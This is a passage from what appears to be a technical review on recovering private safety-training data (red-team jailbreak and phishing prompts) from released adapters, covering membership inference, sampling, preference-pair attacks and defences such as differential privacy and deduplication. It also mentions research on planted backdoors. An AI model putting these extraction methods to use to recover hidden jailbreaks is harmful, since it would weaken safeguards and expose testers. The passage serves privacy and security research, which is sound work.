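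Varied prompts seem much harder to recover by sampling. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) planted backdoors, such as obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, that respond to meaning instead of a fixed string. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and the rest were mostly ordinary instructions. They tried the sampling method on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Safety prompts in a general chat model's training data resemble this case more than the first, because they are a small share of the data and rarely repeat one string.

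For the adapter trained on 10,000 phishing prompts, an outsider should sample from the opening marker twice, with and without the adapter attached. The base model is usually a chat model already, so most of its samples will reflect its earlier post-training, and only differences between the two sets can be attributed to the adapter. As with amplification, the result would depend largely on whether the developer masked the prompts during training. Phishing requests should become far more common with the adapter if the prompts were unmasked, but the two sets might be almost the same if the prompts were masked and the responses were stock refusals.

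The outsider could also steer the samples with a system prompt. Xu and colleagues got maths questions by adding one that described a maths assistant. A system prompt about suspicious emails would produce plenty of phishing requests with or without the adapter, so a request would count as evidence only if the adapter made it much more likely.

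## Testing candidate texts against a released model

An outsider who already has a text can use membership inference to try to determine whether the developer trained on it. The text might come from a public collection of jailbreaks, a red-team tester's own records, or samples from the model. The test checks whether fine-tuning raised the probability of this text more than that of similar texts.

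### Comparing probabilities before and after fine-tuning

The simplest test that uses the base model computes

score(x) = log p_tuned(x) − log p_base(x)

and concludes that x was a training example if the score is above a threshold. Suppose the developer of the phishing adapter left the prompts unmasked, and an outsider tests two requests. The log-probabilities are invented.

| Candidate | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Score |
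|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a phishing email", a common request that is not in the training data | −12 | −11 | 1 |
| A 30-token request about a dental clinic's payroll, which is in the training data | −70 | −58 | 12 |

With a threshold of 6, the test classifies both requests correctly. An outsider with only the fine-tuned model would probably misclassify both, because that model gives the common request a far higher probability. Subtracting the base model's figure corrects for how predictable each request was before fine-tuning.

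Telling a training prompt from an unseen prompt of the same kind is much harder, because fine-tuning on phishing requests makes all phishing requests more likely. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 10,000 synthetic lessons. Fine-tuning raised the log-probability by an average of 0.393 per token on the training lessons and 0.331 on unseen lessons. At those rates, the 30-token request would score about 12 if the developer had trained on it and 10 if not, so a threshold of 6 would accept it either way.

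The outsider therefore has to set the threshold using prompts that resemble the candidates but that the developer can't have used, such as ones written after the release. If the new prompts differ in style or mention recent events, the test may detect only that difference. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) notes that many apparent successes at detecting pre-training data came from such mismatches.

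### Why average results mislead

The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is a more useful measure of a membership test than the AUC, which researchers often report. To compute it, researchers set the threshold so that, say, only 1% of texts from outside the training set pass, then measure the share of training texts that pass. The AUC is the chance that a random training text outscores a random text from elsewhere. A test can have a good AUC and still perform poorly at the highest scores, which are the only ones an outsider acts on.

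A test can have a high AUC and still find few training texts at a low false-positive rate. Ilić and colleagues applied the simple base-model comparison to a LoRA adapter for Llama-2 7B trained on news items and got an AUC of 0.844. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the same test found only 3.8% of the training texts, while a better score, described below, found 46.7%.

Suppose an outsider tests 10,000 public jailbreak prompts, 100 of which the developer used in training. At a false-positive rate of 1%, either method would wrongly flag 99 prompts. The simple comparison would correctly flag about four, so nearly all of its flags would be wrong. The better score would correctly flag about 47, but about two-thirds of its flags would still be wrong. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because a test that labeled every prompt "not in the training data" would be 99% accurate without detecting any of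 the 100 prompts the developer used.

The simple comparison can rank unseen texts near the top because they contain words that recur throughout the training data. Chen and colleagues found that the tokens with the largest gains gained about as much in unseen texts as in training texts. In the phishing data, "invoice" might be such a word, and a few uses could give an unseen prompt a very high score. They instead slide short windows along the text and count the windows in which the fine-tuned model does better, ignoring by how much. Across eleven datasets, this method had an average true-positive rate of 14.6% at 1% false positives, compared with 5.2% for the strongest earlier attack.

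Ilić and colleagues look only at tokens where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. They divide the sum of the increases in log-probability at those tokens by the sum of the decreases. During training, the push on a correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. Training on a text therefore gives its poorly predicted tokens a much larger push than its well-predicted ones, often without making them the top prediction. The test needs only one pass through each model.

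### Tests on LoRA adapters

*LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who downloads an adapter and knows its base model. It compares ten existing attacks and five new ones. Some use the loss on the text or on its least likely tokens. Others use gradients, or measure how the loss changes when the attacker rewords the text or adds noise to the weights. Each new attack takes an existing score and subtracts the same score computed on the base model.

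Rank-4 adapters for GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2 7B were trained on three datasets: news items to classify, conversations with a chat assistant, and medical exam questions. Training made three passes over 8,000 or 10,000 examples for each adapter. The test used 512 training examples and 512 examples that were not used in training. These are the AUCs for Llama-2, with and without the base model.

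| Score | News | Conversations | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.648 | 0.530 | 0.600 |
| Loss, compared with base | 0.705 | 0.583 | 0.609 |
| Least likely tokens (Min-K%++) | 0.735 | 0.687 | 0.689 |
| Least likely tokens, compared with base | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 |

The last row has the best results in the study for these three adapters. Comparing with the base model usually helped, though by only 0.009 in one of these cases. The adapters for the two smaller models leaked less, with best AUCs between 0.546 and 0.721. Training for ten epochs raised the best AUC close to 1 in some cases, but by then the models were overfitting and doing worse on new text. Ran and colleagues report no true-positive rates at low false-positive rates, so an outsider can't tell, even from an AUC of 0.775, how many of the top-scoring prompts would be real.

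A fine-tuned model can be a better reference than the base model. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) also tested a reference model fine-tuned on other examples from the same dataset, which should cancel the gain that all texts of that kind share. With Pythia-2.8B on medical instructions, this raised the true-positive rate at 1% false positives from 24.4% to 41.4%. On another healthcare dataset, the test found no more than 3% of the training texts with either reference. An outsider could similarly train a reference adapter on public jailbreaks, but it would help only if those jailbreaks resembled the private prompts. A reference that Ran and colleagues trained on a different collection of news generally worked less well than the base model.

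Full fine-tuning makes training texts far easier to detect than LoRA does. Ilić and colleagues trained three models both ways on the same news articles. At a 1% false positive rate, they detected 99.0% of the training texts for a fully fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and 17.6% for a rank-16 adapter. For the much smaller GPT-2, the figures were 82.6% and 1.5%. They tried only one LoRA configuration, so the gap could differ at other ranks.

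Neither study of adapters shows how well these tests work on safety data. Ran and colleagues trained on whole texts without masking, and Ilić and colleagues used news, encyclopaedia articles and code. If a developer masks the prompts during training, the natural test is to score the reply y given the prompt x, using log p_tuned(y|x) − log p_base(y|x). But a safety adapter should make a stock refusal more likely after any harmful request, whether or not that request was in the training data, so the test would mostly measure how harmful the request is. Nobody has run this test on masked refusal data.

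Borderline requests might be easier to identify as training data than clear-cut ones. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) studies models that label text as safe or unsafe, and reports that the evidence that a text was in the training data is concentrated in examples near the boundary between the two labels. An adapter trained to refuse also has to learn a boundary. If it behaves similarly, a request for a fake phishing email for staff training would be easier to detect than a plain request to steal passwords, which the adapter would refuse even if it had not been trained on it.

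An outsider with the weights can also train the model further as part of the test. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) gives the model the start of a candidate text and uses reinforcement learning to reward continuations that resemble the real one. After these updates, the membership score is how closely new continuations match the real one. The method assumes that reinforcement learning brings out what the weights already contain and adds little. It takes much more compute than two passes through a model, and the outsider must already have the whole text.

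### Tests on preference pairs

Preference training raises one answer relative to another, so a membership test can use both. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, introduced an attack called PREMIA that computes the ratio

ρ(y) = π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

where π is the trained model and π₀ is a reference, usually the model from before preference training. A high ratio for the preferred answer or a low one for the rejected answer is evidence of membership. To test the whole pair, PREMIA subtracts the second ratio from the first. The prompt is only a condition in these formulas, so masking it does not rule out the attack.

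Feng and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on two public preference datasets. These are the AUCs for Mistral-7B trained with DPO or with reinforcement learning using a separate reward model.

| Dataset and training method | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Whole pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange answers, DPO | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Stack Exchange answers, reinforcement learning | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
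| Film reviews, DPO | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Film reviews, reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The results for reinforcement learning fit the low memorisation that Pappu and colleagues found when preference pairs reached the main model only through a reward model. Feng and colleagues attribute the gap between the datasets to task difficulty. Stack Exchange votes follow no simple rule, but in the film reviews the preferred answer was always the more positive one. Mistral learned this rule within a fifth of an epoch, so there was little need to memorise individual pairs to fit the preferences.

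Safety preferences could resemble either dataset, since they might follow an easy rule like "prefer the refusal" or a harder policy with many exceptions. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (Yang, Liu and Li, 2026) reports the closest test to real safety data. Yang, Liu and Li used DPO to train adapters for Gemma 2 2B on pairs drawn from a pool of 500 helpfulness and 500 harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF. Training lasted only 100 steps, too few to cover the whole pool, and the test compared up to 100 pairs that an adapter had been trained on with an equal number that it had not. A version of PREMIA still reached an AUC of 0.795 on the harmlessness pairs.

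That figure comes from three training runs with at most 55 harmlessness pairs in each group, and Yang and colleagues treat it as descriptive. The adapters had also barely learned the task. On new harmlessness pairs, they favoured the preferred answer only 44% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. If Feng and colleagues are right that models leak less about individual pairs once they learn the general rule, a working safety adapter could leak less than these did.

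An outsider will also rarely have a complete private preference pair. A tester checking whether a developer used their transcript has the prompt and the unsafe reply they obtained, which may have become the rejected answer. The preferred answer is probably a safe reply that the tester never saw, so they would have to use the rejected answer alone, which was a weaker test on Stack Exchange.

In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who has the prompt and both answers and wants to know which one the annotator preferred. Swapping the answers changes the training gradient by β[∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)], up to sign, so everything the gradient reveals about the choice lies along one direction. This attack matters for political or ethical questions, where a choice may reveal the annotator's beliefs. But when one answer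 refuses to help with a crime and the other helps, anyone can guess the choice without the model.

These tests detect little after reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. In an experiment in *From Representation to Readout* (2026), 64 of 640 training questions came from a maths benchmark. The model's accuracy on those questions rose from 14.1% to 17.0%, while its accuracy on 64 held-out questions fell from 13.2% to 8.8%. Although training had affected the two sets differently, tests based on the probability of the reference answers found little, because the reward never used those answers.

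### Choosing public texts that fit the delta

Membership tests check texts one at a time. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, search a large public collection for a set of texts that could together have produced the delta. Write θ₀ for the base weights, θ_f for the fine-tuned weights, and g(x) for the change in weights from one small training step on text x. Their method, SELECT, looks for a batch B that makes

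Σ g(x) · (θ_f − θ₀)

as large as possible, with the sum running over the texts in B.

Taking the texts with the highest individual scores works badly, because they tend to be near-duplicates. Suppose the delta points along (1, 1). Two almost identical texts each give a step of (4, 1), and a third gives (0, 3). The first two score higher, at 5 each against 3, but their steps add up to (8, 2), which points well away from the delta. The first and third add up to (4, 4), which points exactly along it. SELECT therefore builds the batch one text at a time, using a running total of the gradients.

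The direction of the steps changes during training, so SELECT also computes gradients at several points on the straight line between the two sets of weights. To save compute, it uses only the last layer's gradients and compresses them. Someone studying a LoRA adapter that leaves that layer unchanged would have to use other layers. Unlike the attack that recovers exact sentences from an update, SELECT works on models trained with Adam.

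In the main tests, Morris and colleagues chose 1,000 texts from a pool of 10,000, trained the base model on them, and compared the result with a model trained on the real 10,000 examples. The first three rows of the table show accuracy on classification tasks. The last row shows perplexity for Llama-3.2-3B, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Task | Random choice | SELECT | Real data |
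|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopaedia categories (DBPedia) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Predicting web documents | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |

The classification tests resemble refusal training with masked prompts, since the model was trained to predict only a short label. They also show how much an outsider can get without finding the right texts. The public passages had no labels, so the fine-tuned model supplied them. Training on randomly chosen passages with these labels gave 65.6% on news topics, and choosing the passages by gradient added about 14 points. The researchers also used a validation set to pick the best version of each retrained model. An outsider would have to approximate that set or do without one.

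### A substitute is not a reconstruction

A dataset can train a similar model without containing any of the original examples. Morris and colleagues measured how close their selections were to the real data by turning each text into a vector and computing how far one set of vectors would have to move to match the other. In the web-document test, SELECT cut the perplexity from 3.31 to 2.30, most of the way to the real data's 2.01, but the distance to the real data barely changed, from 1.331 to 1.329. Vocabulary overlap stayed at about 85%.

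They suggest that the pool and the real data were already so similar that the measures could hardly change. But the distance was larger in this test than in any of the classification tests, which makes that explanation doubtful. In a separate check, they gradually replaced a selection with real training examples, and the distance fell to 0.685. So the measure can detect a real recovery, and it showed almost none in this test.

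SELECT might do better when the pool includes the real examples. Morris and colleagues tested pools containing about 10% to 90% real data. As the share of real data rose, the retrained model became more accurate and the selected texts became closer to the real data. However, a random selection would also contain more real examples as their share rose, so this result doesn't establish how well SELECT picks them out.

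A substitute set of public texts may be enough for a competitor, because it reproduces some of the model's behaviour. Barbero and colleagues demonstrated the same commercial loss with sampled data. The substitute matters much less for a tester's privacy or the secrecy of an attack, because the selected texts were already public. The mixture estimates from Huang and colleagues are limited in the same way, since they describe the proportions of the training data rather than its texts, although they remained accurate whether fine-tuning had stopped early or run too long.

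### Known jailbreaks and new ones

Public jailbreak collections are an obvious source of candidate texts for testing a safety adapter. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes curated safety datasets as the usual material for safety training, and some of these are public, including the one used to train the HARC adapter. An outsider could score every prompt in a collection and pool the results, which worked much better for Banaei and colleagues than testing single texts. This might reveal that a developer had trained on the collection, or on the questions from a public safety test. The outsider could also use SELECT to find prompts in the collection that train a similar adapter, but this would not show whether the developer had used those prompts.

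Neither method can expose a new private prompt unless someone first guesses it. SELECT can only return texts from its pool, and a membership test can only score texts it is given. Because the new prompt is in no public collection, the outsider would need another source of candidates, such as samples from the model, and could then filter them with a membership test.

Testing is most useful when the outsider is missing only a small part of a prompt. Suppose a sample reproduces a private phishing request except for the name of the targeted company. An outsider who can list 1,000 plausible names could put each one into the prompt and rank the results. At a false-positive rate of 1%, about ten wrong names would pass, and the right one might fail. The published rates are for whole passages, so a test that depends on one name would probably do worse.

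## Training methods that leave less of the data in the weights

A developer cannot control which attacks outsiders run on a published adapter, but can train the adapter so that those attacks reveal less about its training data. Most proposed defences come from federated learning, where the attacker is a server or participant who sees updates during training. Several of these defences offer no protection once the developer publishes the trained adapter.

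### Defences built for federated learning

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets a server add up participants' updates without seeing any single one. Homomorphic encryption has a similar effect by letting the server do arithmetic on encrypted numbers. *SHE-LoRA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies homomorphic encryption to LoRA adapters. Encrypting everything is slow, so participants encrypt only the most important columns of the matrix A, which acts directly on the users' data. With batches of eight or more, the attacks tested in the paper recovered nothing from the updates.

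Participants must decrypt the combined weights before using them, and a public release consists of those decrypted weights, so neither method changes what a downloader can learn. A developer who trains alone has no server to hide data from. The methods would be useful if several companies pooled their red-team data to train a shared safety adapter, since the server couldn't read any one company's update. But the finished adapter would reveal as much about the pooled data as if one company had trained it. The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, in which a participant recovers other people's sentences from the combined update, could still work under some conditions.

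Participants can also prune their gradients, sending only the largest entries, or compress them by rounding. In the earlier toy example, every mixture of "open" and "door" had a third number equal to twice the first plus the second. If a participant keeps only the two largest entries of (2, −1, 3, 3), the server receives (0, 0, 3, 3), which no longer fits the pattern, so the token test fails. But an attacker who knows the pruning rule can apply it to the gradient of each guessed text and compare the result with what the server received. Pruning therefore makes inversion harder but sets no limit on what a better attack could recover. It probably protects a finished adapter even less, because the adapter sums many steps and an entry pruned at one step may be kept at another.

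Guo and colleagues recommend larger batches and several training steps between updates. They prove that, under some assumptions, an upper bound on the attacker's error grows with the square root of the batch size. This bound limits how large the error can be, but it doesn't guarantee the defender any minimum error. A finished safety adapter already benefits from many training steps, and the remaining attacks are mostly of other kinds.

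### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy still protects the data after publication, because it limits what the published weights themselves can reveal. Let M be the training procedure, including its random choices, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one example. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible adapters,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

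A small ε means the example hardly changes the probability of any outcome. The term δ allows for rare failures, and developers usually set it well below one divided by the number of examples. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy.

The standard way to train a model like this is DP-SGD, which changes ordinary gradient descent in four steps:

1. Pick each example for the batch independently, with a small fixed probability.
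2. Compute a separate gradient for each example. If it is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add up these clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
4. Divide by the expected batch size and update the weights.

If the clipping limit C is 1, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5 and shrinks to (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and is unchanged. A prompt can therefore change the sum of the gradients by at most 1, whatever it contains, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect. Every step reveals a little more about the data, so the developer calculates the total privacy loss over the whole run and chooses the noise level σ to keep it within the target ε.

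The differential privacy guarantee holds whatever anyone later does with the weights, unless they use the private data again. It therefore covers weight reading, amplification, sampling, membership tests and attacks not yet invented. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, prove such a guarantee for LoRA adapters trained by reinforcement learning. It covers every checkpoint of the run and holds even if an outsider knows the adapter's starting values and every prompt except one.

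The developer has to keep the random numbers secret. Accidentally uploading the optimiser's state does no harm here, because the state contains only noisy gradients. But if the training script uses one seed for all its random numbers, anyone with the seed could regenerate the noise and subtract it.

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, a membership test's true-positive rate is at most e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a 1% false-positive rate, no test can find more than about 2.7% of the training prompts. With ε = 8, e^ε is 2,981, so the bound is far above 100% and rules out almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues note that studies of private fine-tuning commonly report results at ε = 8.

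The same inequality limits reconstruction. Let O be the set of adapters from which an outsider's method would correctly recover a private detail in one prompt, and let p be the chance of guessing that detail if the developer had never used the prompt. If the developer did train on the prompt, the method succeeds with probability at most e^ε p + δ. The table leaves out δ, which might add 0.001 percentage points for a training set of 10,000 prompts.

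| Private detail | Chance of guessing it | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's name, from a list of 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.27% | None |
| A random six-digit code | 0.0001% | 0.00027% | 0.3% |
| A random ten-digit number | 0.00000001% | 0.00000003% | 0.00003% |

A guarantee too weak to stop membership tests can therefore still prevent an attacker from recovering a phone number. These limits also describe the worst case, and real attacks may be much less successful. Zhao and colleagues leave measuring that gap to future work.

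Differential privacy doesn't hide what many examples share. Removing one of 10,000 phishing prompts leaves an adapter that was still clearly trained on phishing, so an outsider can learn the topic, the rough mixture of the data and the boundaries of the refusal policy. A low ε would be of little use to a vendor who wants to keep the subject of a safety patch secret.

The ε that a developer reports may also leave out some of the privacy loss. Zhao and colleagues' ε covers the final run but not the trial runs used to choose the settings, as is usual in this field. Privacy loss also accumulates across releases. By the simplest rule, five patches trained on the same prompts, each at ε = 2, have a combined ε of 10.

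### Twenty versions of one attack

The guarantee covers one training example, but testers often reword an attack many times, so one secret may be spread over many examples. Suppose a dataset contains 20 variants of the same attack prompt. To compare it with a dataset that has none of them, apply the definition 20 times, removing one variant each time. Under pure differential privacy, each removal multiplies the bound by e^ε, so for k variants

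Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^(kε) Pr[M(D″) ∈ O]

where D″ is the dataset without the variants. If ε is 1 per example, the bound for the group is 20, and e²⁰ is about 485 million. Suppose an outsider had a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing the core of the attack without the adapter. With one variant in the data, the guarantee keeps the chance below three in a billion. With 20 variants, it allows a chance of 49%.

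The result is worse when δ isn't zero, because the allowance for failures also grows, to as much as k e^((k−1)ε) δ. With k = 20 variants, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, that term alone is in the tens of thousands, and since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound provides no guarantee.

Barbero and colleagues found that training examples with many versions were easier to recover, which is consistent with the theory. However, a useless bound doesn't by itself prove that the adapter leaks the attack.

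The developer could set ε to 0.05 per example, which brings the bound for the group back to 1 but requires much more noise. A less wasteful method is to treat all 20 variants as one record, adding up their gradients and clipping the total once. Zhao and colleagues do something similar in reinforcement learning, where the model writes eight replies to each prompt. They combine the eight before clipping, because clipping each reply separately would let one prompt change the sum by 8C.

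Grouping related prompts into single records works only if the developer can tell which prompts belong together, which is difficult when testers borrow each other's techniques. It also leaves fewer records to learn from. If 40 testers wrote 10,000 phishing prompts and the developer treated each tester's prompts as one record to protect that tester, there would be only 40 records, and noise strong enough to hide one of them could obscure most of what the model would learn from the rest.

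Deduplication is simpler. If the developer deletes 19 of the 20 variants, the original guarantee of ε = 1 applies to the attack again. Deduplication should also reduce leakage without differential privacy, given what Barbero and colleagues found. Deleting only exact copies would miss reworded attacks, so the developer would have to compare prompts by meaning. Removing variants can also make the model less safe, since testers often write them to teach the model that rewording a request doesn't make it acceptable.

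### The cost for preference and refusal training

The most direct evidence on using DP-SGD with safety preferences is discouraging. Jiang and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Anthropic's HH-RLHF preferences, with a weak privacy guarantee of ε = 16. On new pairs, the model favoured the preferred answer 55% of the time, compared with 64% after ordinary training and 50% by chance. Training took six times as long because DP-SGD computes a separate gradient for each example. Changing the clipping limit didn't help, but the researchers kept the usual DPO learning rate, and one chosen for noisy training might do better.

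The paper's own method, PrivDPO, reached 63.6% with a much stricter ε of 1, but it did so by protecting less of each example. It hides only which answer the annotator preferred and treats the prompt and both answers as public, so it gives red-team prompts no protection. An ε reported for a release therefore means little unless the developer also states which part of each example it covers.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) are far more optimistic in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*. With a private version of the AdamW optimiser, their preference-trained Llama 8B model scored 1.88 on a reward model at ε = 3, slightly above the 1.87 it scored without privacy. I would expect privacy to lower the score, and the paper's details give reasons to doubt the result.

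The algorithm clips the gradient of the whole batch, but the usual noise calculation requires clipping each example's gradient separately. The score fell from 1.60 at ε = 0, where the model should learn nothing from the data, to 1.49 at ε = 1. The test prompts covered facts, reasoning, summaries and creative writing, so the scores are weak evidence about refusals.

*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) explains why DP-SGD works poorly for preference training. The gradient of an answer's log-probability is the gradient of its probability divided by that probability, so it can become extremely large when the answer is unlikely. Clipping then shrinks some examples' gradients much more than others, which changes the direction of the average gradient as well as its size.

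One approach trains only the reward model with differential privacy. A frozen language model turns each prompt and answer into a vector with a capped norm, and the reward is a weighted sum of that vector's entries. The gradient from one preference pair can't have a norm greater than twice the cap, so the developer can choose a clipping threshold C that rarely shortens a gradient. The original chat model then writes several answers to each request, and the private reward model picks the best. On HH-RLHF, with Gemma-2B-IT as the chat model, this worked better than earlier private methods at every ε tested, and it protects the prompts as well as the preferences.

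The method doesn't produce a safety adapter, since the chat model's weights never change. To get one, a developer could have the private reward model score answers to public prompts and train an adapter on those scores. The reward model's privacy guarantee would carry over to the adapter, because the private prompts would affect it only through the reward model. The guarantee would not carry over if the developer used the private prompts again at this stage.

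Reinforcement learning with checkable answers has produced the best results so far. Zhao and colleagues trained rank-4 adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on about 7,000 questions per task, with ε = 8. They compared each adapter with a control that had the same private training but no reward signal.

| Task | Gain over the control, in percentage points | Share of the non-private gain kept |
|---|---|---|
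| Competition maths (MATH) | 2.65 | 85% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 3.24 | 90% |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 4.26 | 45% |

The gains are small partly because the model had already been post-trained. On MATH, raising the noise to reach ε = 1 lowered accuracy by another 0.57 points.

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning may be more relevant to refusals. At the same ε, supervised training on worked maths solutions produced no detectable improvement over the original model, but it did as well as reinforcement learning on CommonsenseQA, where the target was a four-token answer. Stock refusals are also short and repetitive, so private refusal training might reduce performance less than the preference results suggest, though none of these studies tested this.

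Low rank makes private training easier because DP-SGD adds noise to every trainable parameter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 128 times fewer parameters than a full delta, so the noise vector is about 11 times shorter for the same noise multiplier σ and clipping norm C. The noise still distorts the adapter's gradient by strengthening directions that should be weak. In *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning*, Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025) partly restored the original balance between directions and reached the same performance with less training, without any loss of privacy. They tested models of up to 4 billion parameters on classifying text and describing tables.

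### Whether LoRA is private by itself

Some researchers argue that LoRA already contains the noise that differential privacy needs. Malekmohammadi and Farnadi (2024), in *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching*, study a variant that freezes the matrix A at its random starting values A₀ and trains only B. Under plain gradient descent, the final weights are

W_T = W₀ − η (Σ Gₜ) A₀ᵀA₀

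where η is the learning rate and Gₜ is the gradient that full fine-tuning would use at step t. With the right scaling, the random matrix A₀ᵀA₀ equals the identity on average. The update is therefore the full one plus a random error, which grows as the rank falls. They prove that this error provides differential privacy under certain conditions.

Those conditions rule out ordinary training. The proof requires the summed gradient to be strong in every direction, whereas fine-tuning gradients concentrate in a few. It also requires a quantity Γ to exceed 1. Putting the most favourable values that their assumptions allow into the formula for Γ gives

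Γ ≤ b / 4n

where b is the batch size and n is the length of the matrix's shorter side. For GPT-2, with n = 768, a batch would need more than 3,072 examples before the guarantee said anything. Their own experiments used batches of 8 and 16.

Hu, Düngler and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *LoRA and Privacy*, where they prove that LoRA without added noise isn't differentially private for any ε. The disagreement probably arises because random error protects data only while the error stays secret, and an adapter with a frozen A has A₀ in the file. Because two different datasets almost never produce the same delta, an outsider who knows all the training examples but one can work out the delta each candidate for the missing example would produce and see which matches.

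To confirm this, Hu and colleagues ran 2,000 trials on small photographs, with ranks from 16 to 512. Their membership test had an AUC of at least 0.996 at every rank. The attacker knew every other example and chose a target that was easy to detect. An ordinary outsider could do much less, but differential privacy has to hold even against an attacker this strong.

LoRA often reduces leakage to ordinary attackers. Malekmohammadi and Farnadi trained GPT-2 for 20 epochs on three text datasets, using rank 16 for the adapters. The table shows the share of training texts that a membership test identified at a 1% false positive rate.

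| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA with A frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 13.0% | 8.1% | 4.5% |
| Medical papers (PubMed) | 6.5% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| Penn Treebank | 65.8% | 59.9% | 55.6% |

The test still found more than half of the training texts on Penn Treebank. The adapters also predicted new text less well than the fully fine-tuned models, so they may have leaked less partly because they learned less. These results don't show how much a particular safety adapter would leak.

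LoRA's randomness can support private training, but it can't replace added noise. Hu and colleagues prove that combining noise with a low-rank random projection can give a stronger privacy guarantee than the same noise alone.

### Mixing in unrelated text

Mixing unrelated text into the training data is a much easier defence. Minder and colleagues tried it in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* as a way to reduce overfitting. They trained three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 40,000 documents of false facts, mixed with between 4,000 and 80,000 pieces of ordinary web text.

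Even 4,000 pieces substantially weakened the traces that the Activation Difference Lens detects. With equal amounts of each kind of text, the investigating agent could no longer reliably identify even the broad topic. With 80,000 pieces, text generated by steering with the activation difference was about as unlike the training documents as it would have been without fine-tuning, though some relevant words still appeared for Qwen3 1.7B.

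The defence sometimes weakened the intended learning. In Llama 3.2 1B, 4,000 pieces were enough to remove the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The trade-off was smaller in the other two models. Training on fewer false-fact documents also weakened both the trace and the learning.

Mixing may hide the data from only one method. Kocher and colleagues still found relevant words in diluted models by comparing predictions. The private documents also remain in the training set, and the model trains on each of them as often as before. A developer who relies on mixing should test the adapter with several methods, including sampling and amplification.

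Mixing in general data can also conflict with safety training. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that LoRA adapters trained only on harmful requests and safe replies had the best balance of safety and general ability. Under full fine-tuning, adding general data compromised safety, though one model trained on a mixture still resisted nearly all the jailbreaks in two tests. A developer who therefore trains a safety patch only on safety data will be using the kind of narrow data that leaves the clearest traces.

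### Masking, fewer passes and rewritten prompts

Masking the prompts has few drawbacks, and it made verbatim extraction harder in both of the earlier studies of deliberate data theft. But it does not guarantee that the prompts cannot be extracted, because the model still processes them.

Fewer passes over the data should also help. Ran and colleagues' membership tests became much more accurate once long training had made the models overfit, so stopping earlier would have improved both privacy and quality. Extra steps are less of a problem under differential privacy, because the developer can compensate with more noise. Zhao and colleagues doubled the number of steps from 50 to 100 and kept the same ε by raising σ only from 0.484 to 0.520.

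A developer can also have a model paraphrase every private prompt and train only on the new versions. The adapter can't reveal wording, names or numbers it was never trained on, so this protects testers' personal details as long as the paraphrases leave them out. It protects the attacks much less, because they often still work after rewording. Training on several paraphrases of each prompt could even increase leakage, because near-duplicates are the easiest data to recover.

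Differential privacy can make the rewriting safer. Zhao and colleagues describe earlier work that trains a text generator with differential privacy, samples synthetic instructions from it and uses those for ordinary alignment training. The generator's privacy guarantee then extends to everything trained on its output. Zhao and colleagues rejected this method for their own maths problems because a synthetic problem has no verified answer. Refusal training avoids this problem because a stock refusal suits any harmful request the generator writes. Near-duplicates remain a risk, though, because a generator trained on 20 variants of one attack might reproduce it.

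## Choosing what to publish and in what form

A developer can publish safety training as an adapter, a full checkpoint or a series of checkpoints, or keep the weights private and only let users query the model. This choice determines which attacks an outsider can try.

### What each form gives an outsider

| Form of release | What it shows of the delta | Attacks an outsider can try |
|---|---|---|
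| Adapter for a public base model | The exact delta | Every attack on finished weights |
| Merged checkpoint, public base | The same delta, up to rounding | Every attack on finished weights |
| Merged checkpoint, private base | Nothing directly | Sampling, and membership tests that need no base model |
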